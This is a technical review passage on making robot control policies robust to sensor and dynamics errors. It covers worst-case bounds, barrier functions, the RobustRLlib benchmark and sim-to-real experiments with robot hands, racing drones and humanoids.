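Robots move through continuous space, so a common approach, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain, is to build a finite model of the physical system and verify the model instead. Such models soon become too large as coordinates are added, so other methods work with whole regions of the state space.

Take again the robot that steers back to the middle of a corridor at 2 metres per second for every metre it is off centre, in steps of a tenth of a second. Let x be its true offset, v the sensor error and w the distance a gust moves it in one step. Then

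next x = x − 0.2(x + v) + w = 0.8x − 0.2v + w

If |x| is at most r, |v| at most ε and |w| at most ω, the next offset is at most 0.8r + 0.2ε + ω, which is no larger than r if r = ε + 5ω. With ε = 5 cm and ω = 2 cm, r is 15 cm, so a robot that starts within 15 cm of the centre stays there forever as long as both errors stay within their limits. Each centimetre of sensor error adds 1 cm to r, and each centimetre of gust per step adds 5 cm.

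The same calculation can include an error in the motor model. If the motor may deliver as little as half the expected speed, the worst case is 0.9r + 0.1ε + ω, and the robot needs 25 cm.

When a neural network chooses the commands, no such formula exists. Verification software instead bounds the network's outputs over a region of inputs and computes a region that contains every possible next state. Each computed region is slightly too large, and the next calculation starts from it. The guarantee still holds for every allowed combination of errors over the stated number of steps, but after many steps the region may be wider than the corridor. Dividing the region into smaller pieces helps, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of coordinates.

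### Barrier functions with uncertain measurements

A controller can restrict each command so that the robot never leaves a safe region, instead of predicting where the robot can go. A *barrier function* h is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. If h never decreases faster than αh, for some constant α, its decrease slows as it approaches zero and it never becomes negative.

For a vehicle driving towards a wall, h can be the distance x. Let u be the commanded speed and D the most that wind can add to it. The condition is then u + D ≤ αx. The vehicle knows only a measured distance x̂, which may be wrong by up to ε. A *measurement-robust* barrier function requires the condition to hold for every true distance that fits the reading, so

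u ≤ α(x̂ − ε) − D

With α = 1 per second, ε = 0.3 metres and D = 0.3 metres per second, a reading of 2 metres allows a speed of 1.4 metres per second. At a reading of 0.5 metres, a controller that allows for both errors must back away at 0.1 metres per second, while one that allows for only one of them could still drive forward at up to 0.2 metres per second.

The vehicle is guaranteed never to touch the wall if both limits hold and it can carry out every command. If it can stop but not reverse, a steady wind may push it into the wall. The example also assumes that speed changes instantly. For a heavy vehicle, h must include the braking distance, and errors in the speed reading or the assumed grip then reduce the margin too.

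### Perception with a learned error bound

Both methods need a value for ε. If a neural network estimates position from camera images, engineers have to measure its error at known positions and assume a limit on how quickly the error changes between them. Suppose they test it every 20 cm across the corridor, find errors of at most 5 cm, and assume that the error changes by at most 0.5 cm per centimetre of movement. Every position between two test points is within 10 cm of one of them, so the error is at most 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 cm.

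This bound holds only in the tested area. The robot stays in that area only if the error is small, which in turn depends on the robot staying there. The argument works if the robot starts inside the area and no single step can take it out. With ε = 10 cm and ω = 2 cm, the robot needs r = 10 + 5 × 2 = 20 cm, so the guarantee holds indefinitely if the tests covered 20 cm on either side of the centre.

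If the gusts are twice as strong as the designers assumed, the robot needs 30 cm. It can then drift to positions where nobody tested the camera, and the bound on the observation error no longer applies. An error in the dynamics can therefore invalidate a guarantee about perception even though the camera has not changed. A change in lighting would invalidate that guarantee directly, because the same position would produce a different image.

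### Certificates from sampled environments

Designers can test a system even when they cannot analyse it. They draw environments at random, each with its own friction, load, wind and sensor error, and run the fixed policy once in each. If the policy fails with probability q in a randomly drawn environment, it passes N independent tests with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. After 300 tests without a failure, the designers can state with 95% confidence that q is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The method's main advantage is that the number of tests required does not depend on the size of the neural network or the number of coordinates.

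Tests must include both errors at once. Suppose the sensing error and the gust at the barrier are independent, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.3 metres towards the barrier. No test with only one of the errors will end in a crash. With both, the total exceeds half a metre in 5.6% of cases.

As with domain randomization, the guarantee covers only environments from the same distribution. It also requires the designers to choose the policy before the tests. If they try 50 policies on the same 300 environments and pick one that never failed, the 95% limit on its failure probability rises from 1% to about 2.3%.

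Designers can also combine sampling with a worst-case proof. For each sampled floor and load, they can check whether a certificate covers every sensor error up to ε. If 300 sampled environments all pass, they can state with 95% confidence that in at least 99% of environments from that distribution, no sensor error within the limit causes a failure. This guarantee is probabilistic over the dynamics and worst-case over sensor errors, which suits a delivery robot whose floors vary in known ways but whose scanner may encounter arbitrary reflections.

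## Simulation tests of policies against errors they were not trained for

The policies that provably withstand one kind of error but not the other are extreme, such as one that takes the same action whatever it observes. Trained neural networks may generalize better, because training against one error could produce generally useful skills, such as regaining balance. Researchers can test this easily in simulation by training a policy against one error, freezing it and exposing it to another.

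Mandlekar and colleagues considered changed dynamics, process noise and observation noise together in 2017. The 2020 real-world RL suite covered delays and combinations of errors, but Chen and colleagues say it evaluated no robust algorithms. Its results could therefore show how fragile standard methods are, but not whether a defence against one error helps against another.

On their 2025 benchmark, Gu and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), with observation and action noise. Scores on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the agents had not trained with it. They tested the robust algorithms against changes in the environment instead. In two of these tests, a robot arm had to open a door or lift an object while features of the scene, such as the object's position and colour, varied together. RSC,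 which trains agents to ignore such correlations, earned steadier rewards than ATLA, which trains a policy in alternation with a learned observation adversary. This is weak evidence that ATLA's defence fails to carry over to changes in the environment, because the agents also met the altered scenes during training, and RSC is designed for this kind of alteration.

### The design of RobustRLlib

RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, applies the same tests to many methods. It contains 23 algorithms: six standard, 15 robust and two that also enforce safety limits. Some learn *online*, by acting in a simulator, and others *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings. For the main tests, they trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds, froze the policies and ran each one for 20 episodes per condition. They rescaled returns so that 0 is roughly the score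 of a random policy and 100 that of a strong one.

The 273 perturbation configurations form three groups:

| Group | Configurations | Algorithms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grid | 220 | 20 | gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction, wind and, in mazes, hostile changes to actions |
| Single shifts on Hopper | 44 | 16 | observation, action, dynamics and delay, one at a time |
| Compound tests | 9 | 2 | several factors, separately and together |

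On the main grid, robust methods scored on average 10.3 points more than standard ones at the mildest of four levels of change, and 5.1 points more at the strongest. Both groups lost points as the changes grew. The lead may have narrowed partly because of how the methods were trained. On the walking tasks, domain randomization varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% in training. The test levels for these tasks run from 10% to 40%, so three of the four exceed the training range.

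The main grid contains no observation errors, so the 10.3-point lead is almost entirely a result about dynamics, even though several of the robust methods in the average were designed for false observations.

### Defences that carried over

Because of that mismatch, the main grid can test whether robustness to one type of error carries over to another. Three of the online methods, RSC and two versions of ATLA, target false observations or misleading cues, yet under the grid's changed physics they beat the standard algorithms they build on by an average of 5.5 points (95% interval 2.8 to 8.3). Domain randomization and RARL, which train in altered physics, gained only slightly more, at 6.6 points (3.8 to 9.6), and the two intervals largely overlap.

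Unequal training budgets may explain part of this. Both versions of ATLA trained for about 5 million steps, while plain PPO, their base algorithm, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept these budgets from the original ATLA experiments. Some of ATLA's gain over PPO could come from the extra training, and a PPO run of 5 million steps would show how much. Algorithms based on SAC had only 1 million steps, but this is less of a disadvantage than it sounds because SAC learns more from each step. On the walking robot Walker2d, 1 million steps of SAC also took twice as long to compute as 2 million of PPO.

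Offline methods gained less. The three that train on futures generated by a learned model scored 9.8 points above the average standard algorithm, but only 2.5 above their base algorithm, with an interval that includes zero. Most of their apparent robustness came from that base algorithm. Recorded data may also contain few examples of the test conditions.

In the single-shift tests on Hopper, DR-SAC, which combines domain randomization with SAC, led under changed dynamics and delayed execution. ATLA-SA-PPO, a version of ATLA with a smoothness penalty and a memory of the last 100 steps, led under observation and action errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's claimed target does not reliably predict its strengths, and the offline leaders varied from one error to the next. Online, however, DR-SAC and ATLA-SA-PPO each won the category they were designed for, plus one that their targets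 did not predict.

ATLA may do well against action errors because false observations do harm by causing wrong actions, so an agent trained against them gets a lot of practice at recovering from such actions. The tests cannot confirm this, because the two leaders, ATLA and DR-SAC, also differ in base algorithm, training budget and memory. On walking tasks, algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally outscored those that do not, such as PPO, so DR-SAC may owe some of its lead under changed dynamics to SAC. The ranking also comes from a single simulated one-legged robot and may not hold for others.

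### Several errors at once

For the compound tests, Chen and colleagues used ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, which they considered their strongest online and offline methods, respectively. Each had the largest training budget in its category. RORL learns from recorded data and keeps its actions and value estimates similar across neighbouring states.

The Hopper test changed friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the robot, added noise to its motors and delayed its actions by 8 to 16 milliseconds. The other test used Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a target. This test changed masses, damping and motor strength, made the control timing irregular, added sensor noise and moved the target by 25 centimetres.

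Dynamics shifts did the most damage in both tests. Delay came second on Hopper, where it lowered the score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. On Pusher, the moved target came second and lowered the score by a quarter. When all the shifts were combined, both policies kept less than half of their nominal score. On Hopper they must have kept less than about a third, since the combination was worse than any single shift, including delay.

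These results are poor evidence that dynamics errors are worse than observation errors in general. Both policies had trained against observation errors, which should make those errors seem less harmful. The Hopper test includes no observation error, and the Pusher test varies the dynamics far more than the observations. The masses of the Pusher arm's links ranged from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values, and most controllers would fail with an arm 32 times too heavy, even with accurate sensors. The damping of its joints varied by a factor of up to 1,800, while the sensor noise had a standard deviation of an eighth of each reading's usual spread.

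### Training for uncertain dynamics, testing on noise

In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) train agents only against uncertain dynamics, then test them under noisy observations and random actions as well as changed physics.

Their agents prepare for the worst kernel within a KL divergence ε of the nominal one. A large ε from the start can stop an agent from learning anything, so the method begins with a small one and adjusts it after each round of training:

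ε ← ε + λ [2α(ε_target − ε) − β γ/(1 − γ)]

λ and α control how fast ε changes. The first term in the brackets raises ε towards its target, and the second lowers it in proportion to β, the average worst-case value that the agent would lose at each step per unit of growth in ε. The factor γ/(1 − γ) adds up this loss over future steps. ε therefore grows quickly once the agent can cope with more uncertainty. Unless β falls to zero, ε settles somewhat below the target, so the final policy has trained for a smaller uncertainty set than its designers specified.

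Satheesh and colleagues trained three standard algorithms for 1 million steps on four simulated robots, with five seeds each. One test added Gaussian noise to the observations, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.5. Another replaced 10% to 50% of actions with random ones. A third rescaled each physical parameter by a random amount, up to a limit that ranged from 10% to 50%. The table gives average returns for PPO on HalfCheetah.

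| Training | Observation noise 0.1 | Observation noise 0.5 | Physics ±10% | Physics ±50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,280 | 175 | 1,468 | 386 |
| Fixed ε | 1,041 | 34 | 1,517 | 478 |
| Growing ε | 2,185 | 546 | 2,339 | 935 |

In the first two rows, policies trained with a fixed ε scored higher than plain PPO at all five levels of changed physics and lower at all five levels of observation noise. This is weak evidence that protecting a policy against one error weakens it against the other, because the confidence intervals overlap and only one of the other eleven combinations of robot and algorithm shows the same pattern. In that combination, the Humanoid robot trained with the DDPG algorithm, the fixed ε lowered scores under noise by about 5% or less. With DDPG on HalfCheetah, it helped at four of the five noise levels and hurt at three of the five physics levels. With PPO on Hopper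 and Walker2d, it lowered the score in every test, including the ones it was meant for.

Training with a growing ε does seem to carry over to observation noise. On HalfCheetah with PPO, it improved the score by 71% under mild observation noise and by 59% under mild changes in physics, although the agent had trained only for changes in physics. At least some of this gain comes from running better in general rather than from robustness, since the training curves show the method often overtaking plain training on the unaltered task. Between the mildest and the strongest observation noise, the method lost 1,639 points and plain PPO lost 1,105, but the method started from a higher score and kept 25% of it, while plain PPO kept 14%. Whether the method made the policy more robust to noise therefore depends on whether robustness is measured by points lost or by the share of the score kept.

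The study also includes a baseline labelled domain randomization, which draws ε at random but does not vary the simulator's physics. The baseline's results therefore do not show how ordinary domain randomization would perform under sensor noise.

### A robot that works from camera images

The ranking of errors reverses in another of Chen and colleagues' tests. They fine-tuned π0.5, a *vision-language-action* model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The training demonstrations showed a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse. They then altered eight factors one at a time in simulation. At the strongest level tested, the policy kept 0.95 of its nominal performance under changed gravity, but only 0.33 under image blur.

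How much an image changed did not predict how much performance fell. Blur altered the images by only 13% but did more harm than a change in brightness, which altered them about seven times as much and barely reduced performance. A likely reason is that blur hides the edges of the battery and its slot, which are still visible in a darker image.

The test measures performance by how closely the robot's joints follow a recorded demonstration, not by how often the robot inserts the battery. A robot could follow the recording almost perfectly and miss the slot by a millimetre, or insert the battery by a different route and score badly. The metric may also overstate the policy's robustness to changed gravity. If the arms' motor controllers use feedback to correct errors in joint angle, they cancel most of a constant extra load before it affects tracking, whatever the neural network does, but they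 cannot correct a wrong command caused by the network misjudging a blurred image.

The contrast with Hopper and Pusher still makes sense because those policies received accurate joint angles and speeds, and Hopper had to keep its balance. The two-armed robot had to find small objects in images. An engineer who treated the Hopper result as a general rule would spend this robot's budget on physics instead of the better camera it needed.

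### No common unit of error

All these rankings compare errors of different kinds, and an observation error of 0.1 is not directly comparable to a 10% change in mass. The scores that Satheesh and colleagues report make it possible to convert between them roughly. For each robot and plain training algorithm, the next table gives the change in physics that lowers the average score as much as observation noise of 0.1 does. These values are linearly interpolated between the levels they tested.

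| Robot | PPO | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | ±18% | ±47% | over ±50% |
| Walker2d | ±39% | ±44% | ±27% |
| Hopper | ±44% | over ±50% | ±34% |
| Humanoid | under ±10% | under ±10% | under ±10% |

With PPO, noise of 0.1 does more damage than physics changes of ±30% on Walker2d and Hopper, but less on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. With SAC, the order reverses on HalfCheetah and, narrowly, on Walker2d. Choosing different ranges would also reverse some of these results. The entries in the table are rough because their confidence intervals are wide. The Humanoid scores barely change between the mildest and strongest levels, probably because the robot falls almost at once in all of them, so they are of little use for estimating how much noise does as much damage as a given physics change.

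One difficulty is that the same noise level can be a large error for one sensor and a negligible one for another. Satheesh and colleagues add the same noise to every coordinate of the state. For a joint angle in radians, 0.1 is nearly six degrees, a large error for a balancing robot. For a joint turning at ten radians per second, a speed error of 0.1 is negligible. Some of the RobustRLlib tests instead scale the noise to each reading's usual spread. This makes noise levels comparable across sensors, but it doesn't make sensor noise comparable with errors in mass.

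RobustRLlib's difficulty levels are not uniform either. The mildest change in motor strength is 10% for the walking robots but a 60% cut for a reaching arm, and the arm's "strongest" level doubles its motor strength. Even errors of the same kind and size can differ in effect. When Gu and colleagues let a large language model choose the false readings for a simulated four-legged robot, PPO's performance dropped more than it did under random noise from the same range.

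*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* measures an attack by the share of the return that an agent can still earn. Suppose the best policy earns 100 without interference and 20 under the worst permitted attack. Under an attack with a preservation level of 0.6, an agent that has adapted to the attack must still be able to earn at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The definition covers both false observations and changed dynamics, so it could provide a common unit for them, but the experiments test only observation attacks on HalfCheetah. In those experiments, agents trained against attacks of one fixed size were robust at that size but much less so against far weaker or far stronger attacks, so testing at one strength is not enough.

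Researchers could use this unit to test whether robustness to one kind of error carries over to another. They could train a policy against observation attacks at a level of 0.6 and then test it against dynamics attacks at the same level. If its score fell, they could attribute the drop to the unfamiliar kind of error rather than to a mismatch in attack size. They could not use the unit to determine which error does more damage, because two attacks tuned to leave the same return do equal damage by construction.

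How two methods compare also depends on which score is used. In a drawer-opening test, Chen and colleagues gave the same amount of training to domain randomization and SPiDR, a method that also penalises uncertain safety outcomes. Under physical changes beyond the training range, both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, while domain randomization exceeded it in every episode.

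### Ranges measured on hardware

A more practical solution is to set the size of each error from measurements on a real machine. Chen and colleagues did this for two factors in the battery test. Logs from the real robot showed an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and noise of 0.020 radians in its commands. Both correspond to the second of the four test levels, so the third and fourth levels of these factors are harsher than the logged errors. The scores of 0.95 and 0.33 come from the strongest levels of gravity and blur, so they show where the policy breaks more than the conditions it would meet in use. Gravity varies by only about half a percent over the Earth's surface, and in such tests it mainly stands in for other physical changes.

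The compound tests look similar but are less well grounded, because their ranges come from settings engineers chose when training earlier robots. Engineers often make such ranges wide to be safe, so they may not match the errors a robot actually encounters.

To calibrate a test, engineers can compare a robot's position readings with those of a more accurate motion-capture system, weigh the loads it carries and measure the delay between commands and movements. They can then set each simulated error to the size that real errors of that kind exceed during, say, 5% of the robot's working time. If position errors of that size reduce the policy's return by 2% and loads reduce it by 15%, the engineers should work on the loads first. This method compares errors by how often they occur, so the ranking holds only for one kind of robot in one kind of place.

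Logs from normal operation will miss rare faults, such as a failed sensor, so designers need a separate worst-case limit for them. Measuring each error separately also doesn't show how often errors occur together. For example, rain blurs a car's camera and wets the road at the same time, so a test that draws the two errors independently will include too few cases with both.

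## Experiments on physical robots

A real robot has sensor noise, delays and friction, most of which researchers can't adjust as they can in a simulator. They can still choose which protections against them to include in a policy's training. In an *ablation*, they leave out one protection and compare the resulting policy on the robot with one trained with every protection.

The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) defines the perception gap as the average difference between what the simulated and real sensors report in the same true state. It separates this from the dynamics gap, and both from the performance gap, which is how much worse a given policy performs on the real robot. An ablation measures only performance, so it can miss a large perception or dynamics gap that has little effect on how the policy performs.

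### A pushing arm

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push a puck to within 7 centimetres of a random target, then ran the policy on a real arm without further training. Their simulator varied 95 parameters, including masses, friction, damping and the time between actions, which represented controller delays. It also added noise to every observation, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of that reading's usual spread.

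The simulator was barely calibrated. When the real and simulated arms received the same commands, their joints moved quite differently. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of robot learning, recommends replaying commands in this way to diagnose a dynamics gap. This test works because the commands are fixed in advance, so a false sensor reading cannot change them.

| Training | Successes on the real arm | Success rate |
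|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 25 of 28 | 0.89 ± 0.06 |
| Fixed time between actions | 5 of 17 | 0.29 ± 0.11 |
| No observation noise | 3 of 12 | 0.25 ± 0.12 |
| Fixed masses of the arm's links | 14 of 22 | 0.64 ± 0.10 |
| Fixed puck friction | 13 of 27 | 0.48 ± 0.10 |

Removing observation noise gave the lowest score, but 12 trials are too few to show clearly that this was worse than fixing the time between actions or the friction. The full policy also succeeded in 91% of trials with a packet of crisps stuck under the puck, a change that was not in the simulation.

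### OpenAI's robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained policies in simulation to turn a block to one target orientation after another with a five-fingered hand, then ran them on a real hand. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 successes. Each row of the table shows the results of one trained policy over ten trials, and the ± figures are standard deviations across trials.

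| Training | Tracking of the block | Mean successes | Median | All ten trials, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | motion capture | 18.8 ± 17.1 | 13 | 1, 4, 4, 6, 12, 14, 27, 29, 41, 50 |
| No randomizations | motion capture | 1.1 ± 1.9 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 6 |
| No observation noise | motion capture | 15.1 ± 14.5 | 8.5 | 1, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 23, 35, 45 |
| No physics randomization | motion capture | 3.5 ± 2.5 | 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7 |
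| No unmodelled effects | motion capture | 3.5 ± 4.8 | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 7, 16 |
| All randomizations | cameras | 15.2 ± 14.3 | 11.5 | 1, 2, 3, 8, 10, 13, 15, 26, 28, 46 |
| No observation noise | cameras | 5.9 ± 6.6 | 3.5 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 6, 11, 12, 20 |

The "unmodelled effects" are things the basic simulator leaves out. Slack in the motors, delayed actions and small random pushes on the block are dynamics errors, but the group also includes tracking markers that freeze for a moment, which is an observation error. The row therefore cannot show how much protection against dynamics errors alone helps.

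The trials vary so much that their means are a poor guide. A better comparison pairs every trial of the full policy with every trial of an ablated one and calculates the share of pairs in which the full policy did better, counting each tie as half. If a protection had no effect, this share would fall between about 24% and 76% in 95% of such experiments. With motion capture, the share is 82% for physics randomization and 85% for the unmodelled effects, but only 54% for observation noise. With cameras, the share for observation noise rises to 74%, just inside that range.

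Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute the difference to the sensors. The motion-capture system is accurate to about 20 micrometres, while the position estimates from real camera images were off by 9 millimetres on average. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the two medians. The comparison of pairs also doesn't account for random variation between training runs, since each row comes from a single run.

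Physics randomization greatly increased the amount of training required. With all the randomizations, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach the performance it reached in three years without any. The policy also needed memory to do well on the real hand, where a memoryless policy trained on the same randomizations had a median of 3.5 successes or fewer, compared with 13 for the policy with memory. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its memory could be used to predict correctly in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The policy was thus learning which model was true, as a Bayes-adaptive planner would.

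### What an ablation measures

The two studies' results on observation noise seem to conflict, although both tracked the object with the same make of motion-capture system. One possible reason is that the pushing arm's policy also received the speeds of the joints and the puck, which are harder to measure than positions. Andrychowicz and colleagues withheld the hand's joint and touch sensors from the policy because their noise was hard to simulate. Leaving out a bad sensor protects the policy from that sensor's errors, so adding noise in training helps less. Alternatively, the noise may have made the pushing policy less sensitive to its inputs, which also helped it cope with the poorly calibrated dynamics.

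Neither table shows what share of failures each error causes. Removing physics randomization lowered the hand's mean score by 81%, and so did removing the unmodelled effects. The two drops add up to 162%, so they can't be shares of one total. Either the two protections prevent some of the same failures, or the hand needs both to work at all. An ablation is also little help in explaining why the fully protected policy still dropped the block. Its most common failure was dropping the block while the wrist tilted down, and training a policy with that joint locked raised the median score from 13 to 28.5.

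Both experiments are old, and engineers have since changed what they randomize. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) varies dynamics, sensor noise and observation delay, and also makes randomly chosen joints of a simulated hand keep executing an old command. This imitates motors that respond late or miss a command. Of the measures tested, it had the largest effect on transferring policies to the real hand. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that performance dropped sharply when they held the time between actions constant.

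### Humanoids and legged robots

Recent work on walking robots often separates the two gaps in its design but not in its hardware tests. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) uses a neural network to disturb the torques at a robot's joints during training. It tests the resulting policies in simulation with elastic joints and, separately, on soft or rough ground, so those results isolate motor errors from ground-contact errors. The policies then ran on a real humanoid, TOCABI, where all the errors occurred together.

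*PolySim* (2025) addresses only dynamics uncertainty. It trains one policy in several physics simulators at once, so that the policy cannot rely on the quirks of any one simulator, and deploys it on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The differences between the simulators act as a ready-made uncertainty set, but this set does not cover errors that all the simulators share.

A legged robot that fetches objects needs protection against both dynamics errors and visual errors, and *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator* (2025) lists separate measures for each. To handle dynamics errors, it adds noise to the arm's target positions and shifts the point where the arm attaches to the body. To handle visual errors, it reduces camera images to object outlines and distances before the policy receives them, and varies colours and textures. An error in the assumed mounting point is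 hard to classify as one or the other, because it changes both where the hand ends up after a command and where a camera on the arm appears to be.

### Corrections fitted to a racing drone

Engineers can measure the errors of one machine instead of training for a wide range of errors. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues did this for Swift, a drone that races through a course of square gates using only onboard sensors, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). They first trained a policy in an ordinary simulator and flew it using positions from motion capture. They collected the data for two separate corrections in three flights totaling about 50 seconds.

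The perception correction describes the difference between the drone's own estimate of its position, velocity and orientation and the values from motion capture. This error varied from flight to flight, even at the same point on the course. The researchers therefore fitted a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions, to the error in each of nine coordinates. Each draw gives an error that changes gradually along the course, as the real one did, instead of jumping at every step.

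The dynamics correction describes the difference between predicted and actual acceleration. This error was largely repeatable, so a fixed correction was enough. For any state and thrust, the simulator looks up the five most similar recorded moments and averages their errors. Kaufmann and colleagues added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy further, without randomizing the drone's physics.

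They compared Swift with three baselines only in simulation: a policy trained in a simple simulator, a version of that policy trained with domain randomization, and a controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. The four test settings combined simple or realistic aerodynamics with true states or noisy estimates of them. Swift succeeded in all four. The baselines all finished the course with simple aerodynamics and true states, but none could complete a single lap in any other setting.

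Either error alone was enough to make the rivals fail, so the test does not rank the two errors. The test also favoured Swift, because the noisy estimates came from the same fitted model that Swift had trained on. When the rivals received that model too, they got further round the course under noisy estimates, but only Swift finished reliably.

Swift won 15 of 25 real races against three human champions. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. Swift had no information about its opponent's position, so neither the observation correction nor the dynamics correction could have prevented the collisions between drones. A drone can hit a gate because it misjudges its position, because it turns less sharply than the model predicts, or because its policy flies too close to the gate to save time. The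 published tally does not show which of these caused the four gate collisions.

### Racing without motion capture

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where it beat three human champions. The rules banned motion capture, so the team could not measure its drone's perception errors against known positions as Kaufmann and colleagues had. The team trained the control network on exact simulated states and randomized nearly all the physical parameters, most by 40% or 50%. A separate program estimated the real drone's state from one camera and its motion sensors.

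The table compares their six networks, named after their fastest real times in seconds. Each made 100 simulated flights with 30% randomization.

| Network | Mean time, simulated (s) | Mean time, real (s) | Finished, simulated | Finished, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | 17.60 | 16.56 | 94% | 1 of 4 |
| M17 | 18.00 | 17.28 | 86% | 5 of 7 |
| M18 | 20.11 | 18.76 | 86% | 8 of 12 |
| M19 | 20.17 | 19.56 | 100% | 5 of 7 |
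| M22 | 22.16 | 22.03 | 98% | 7 of 9 |
| M23 | 23.79 | 23.69 | 100% | 38 of 43 |

The simulator predicted the times well but not the crashes. Across all six networks, 94% of simulated flights finished, compared with 78% of real ones. Bahnam and colleagues attribute some of the real crashes to errors in the vision-based state estimate, which the simulator did not model accurately. Most of M23's mishaps had to do with development work or hardware, so perception does not explain the whole difference.

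On the fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds often differed from the nominal model, sometimes by more than 30%, and the drone kept flying. A saturated accelerometer caused more trouble. Hard turns and vibration pushed this sensor past its limit of 16 times gravity, and the false readings made the position estimate inaccurate. The team replaced the readings with accelerations predicted by a model of the drone whenever the two differed too much. M17 crashed in two of four flights without this correction and in none of three with it.

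Seven flights are weak evidence that the remedy worked, because both crashes would fall among the first four flights 29% of the time even if it had no effect. The recorded data from a crash are better evidence. When Bahnam and colleagues later ran the corrected estimator on these data, the path it estimated led into the gate that the drone had hit, while the original estimate had drifted away from the true path.

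In this case, a good dynamics model protected the drone against a sensor fault. It would help less if a propeller were damaged, because the model's predicted accelerations would also be wrong.

Electrical interference in the camera's cable also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone finished the course with half its images corrupted, but crashed in the flight with 75% and in another when the camera stopped working altogether. The team had trained the controller for altered physics but not for false state estimates, so one would expect many of the remaining crashes to come from the estimates, whether or not observation errors are generally worse for drones.

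### Smooth policies and slow motors

Zhang and colleagues' penalty makes a policy choose similar actions in neighbouring states, which protects it against small observation errors. Engineers often hope that this smoothness also helps with unmodelled dynamics. There is reason to expect this when a motor responds more slowly than its model, which is a common error, but the theory gives no reason to expect it in general, since even a perfectly smooth policy can fail when the dynamics change.

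Suppose a simulator assumes that motors respond instantly, while the real motor closes the gap between its output x and the command u at the rate dx/dt = (u − x)/τ. If the command never changes faster than R per second, and the two start out equal, the gap never exceeds τR. At that size, the motor's output changes at R per second, which is fast enough to keep up. For a policy whose action changes by at most L_π per unit of change in its reading, and a reading that changes by at most v per second, this gives

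|u − x| ≤ τ L_π v

For example, the corridor robot steers back to the middle at 2 metres per second for every metre it is off centre. If its reading changes by at most 0.5 metres per second and τ is 0.1 seconds, its sideways speed differs from the command by at most 0.1 metres per second. If L_π were 200 instead of 2, the limit would be 10 metres per second, and the real robot might behave very differently from the simulated one. Smoothness helps because it keeps the policy from issuing commands that the simulator models badly.

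This is consistent with the theory, because the bound covers only model errors that grow with the speed of the commands. It gives no guarantee for a waxed floor or a heavy load, and a smooth policy may correct a slip too slowly. Control theory likewise distinguishes fast vibrations from constant loads.

The drone studies do not show how much smoothness helps on real machines. Kaufmann and colleagues rewarded Swift for changing its commands gradually, but report no flights by a version trained without this reward. In MonoRace, only two of the six networks were trained with a penalty on abrupt commands. They finished 6 of 11 real flights, compared with 58 of 71 for the other four, but they also flew faster and were trained with different rewards. Both studies penalised changes in commands from one moment to the next, not differences between the commands chosen in neighbouring states. A policy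 can therefore change its commands gradually along its usual path and still react sharply to a false sensor reading.

Training with observation noise tends to make a policy less sensitive to its inputs. On the robot hand, leaving the noise out made almost no difference when motion capture was near-perfect, which is indirect evidence that this lower sensitivity adds little protection against unmodelled dynamics. However, those policies also trained with physics randomization, which may already have supplied the same protection. A direct test would compare policies that differ only in the penalty, on the same machine with accurate sensors and a deliberately slowed motor.

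### Robots that follow written instructions

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action policy entirely in simulation on five two-armed tasks, such as pressing a bell and stacking bowls, then tested it in more than 10,000 real trials. They added one protection at a time to a plain simulator, rather than removing one at a time from a full set. The real tests varied the table surface, lighting, objects, distracting items and positions. The table shows the real success rates averaged over the five tasks.

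| Varied in training | Real success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Distracting objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying the table height during training helped most. A higher table puts the policy in a state it was not trained on, but the image is still accurate and the arm responds to commands as before, so this is neither an observation error nor a dynamics error. *Physical AI* calls it a distribution gap and lists it separately from the dynamics gap. The results show which training helped, but they don't show which real change reduced performance most.

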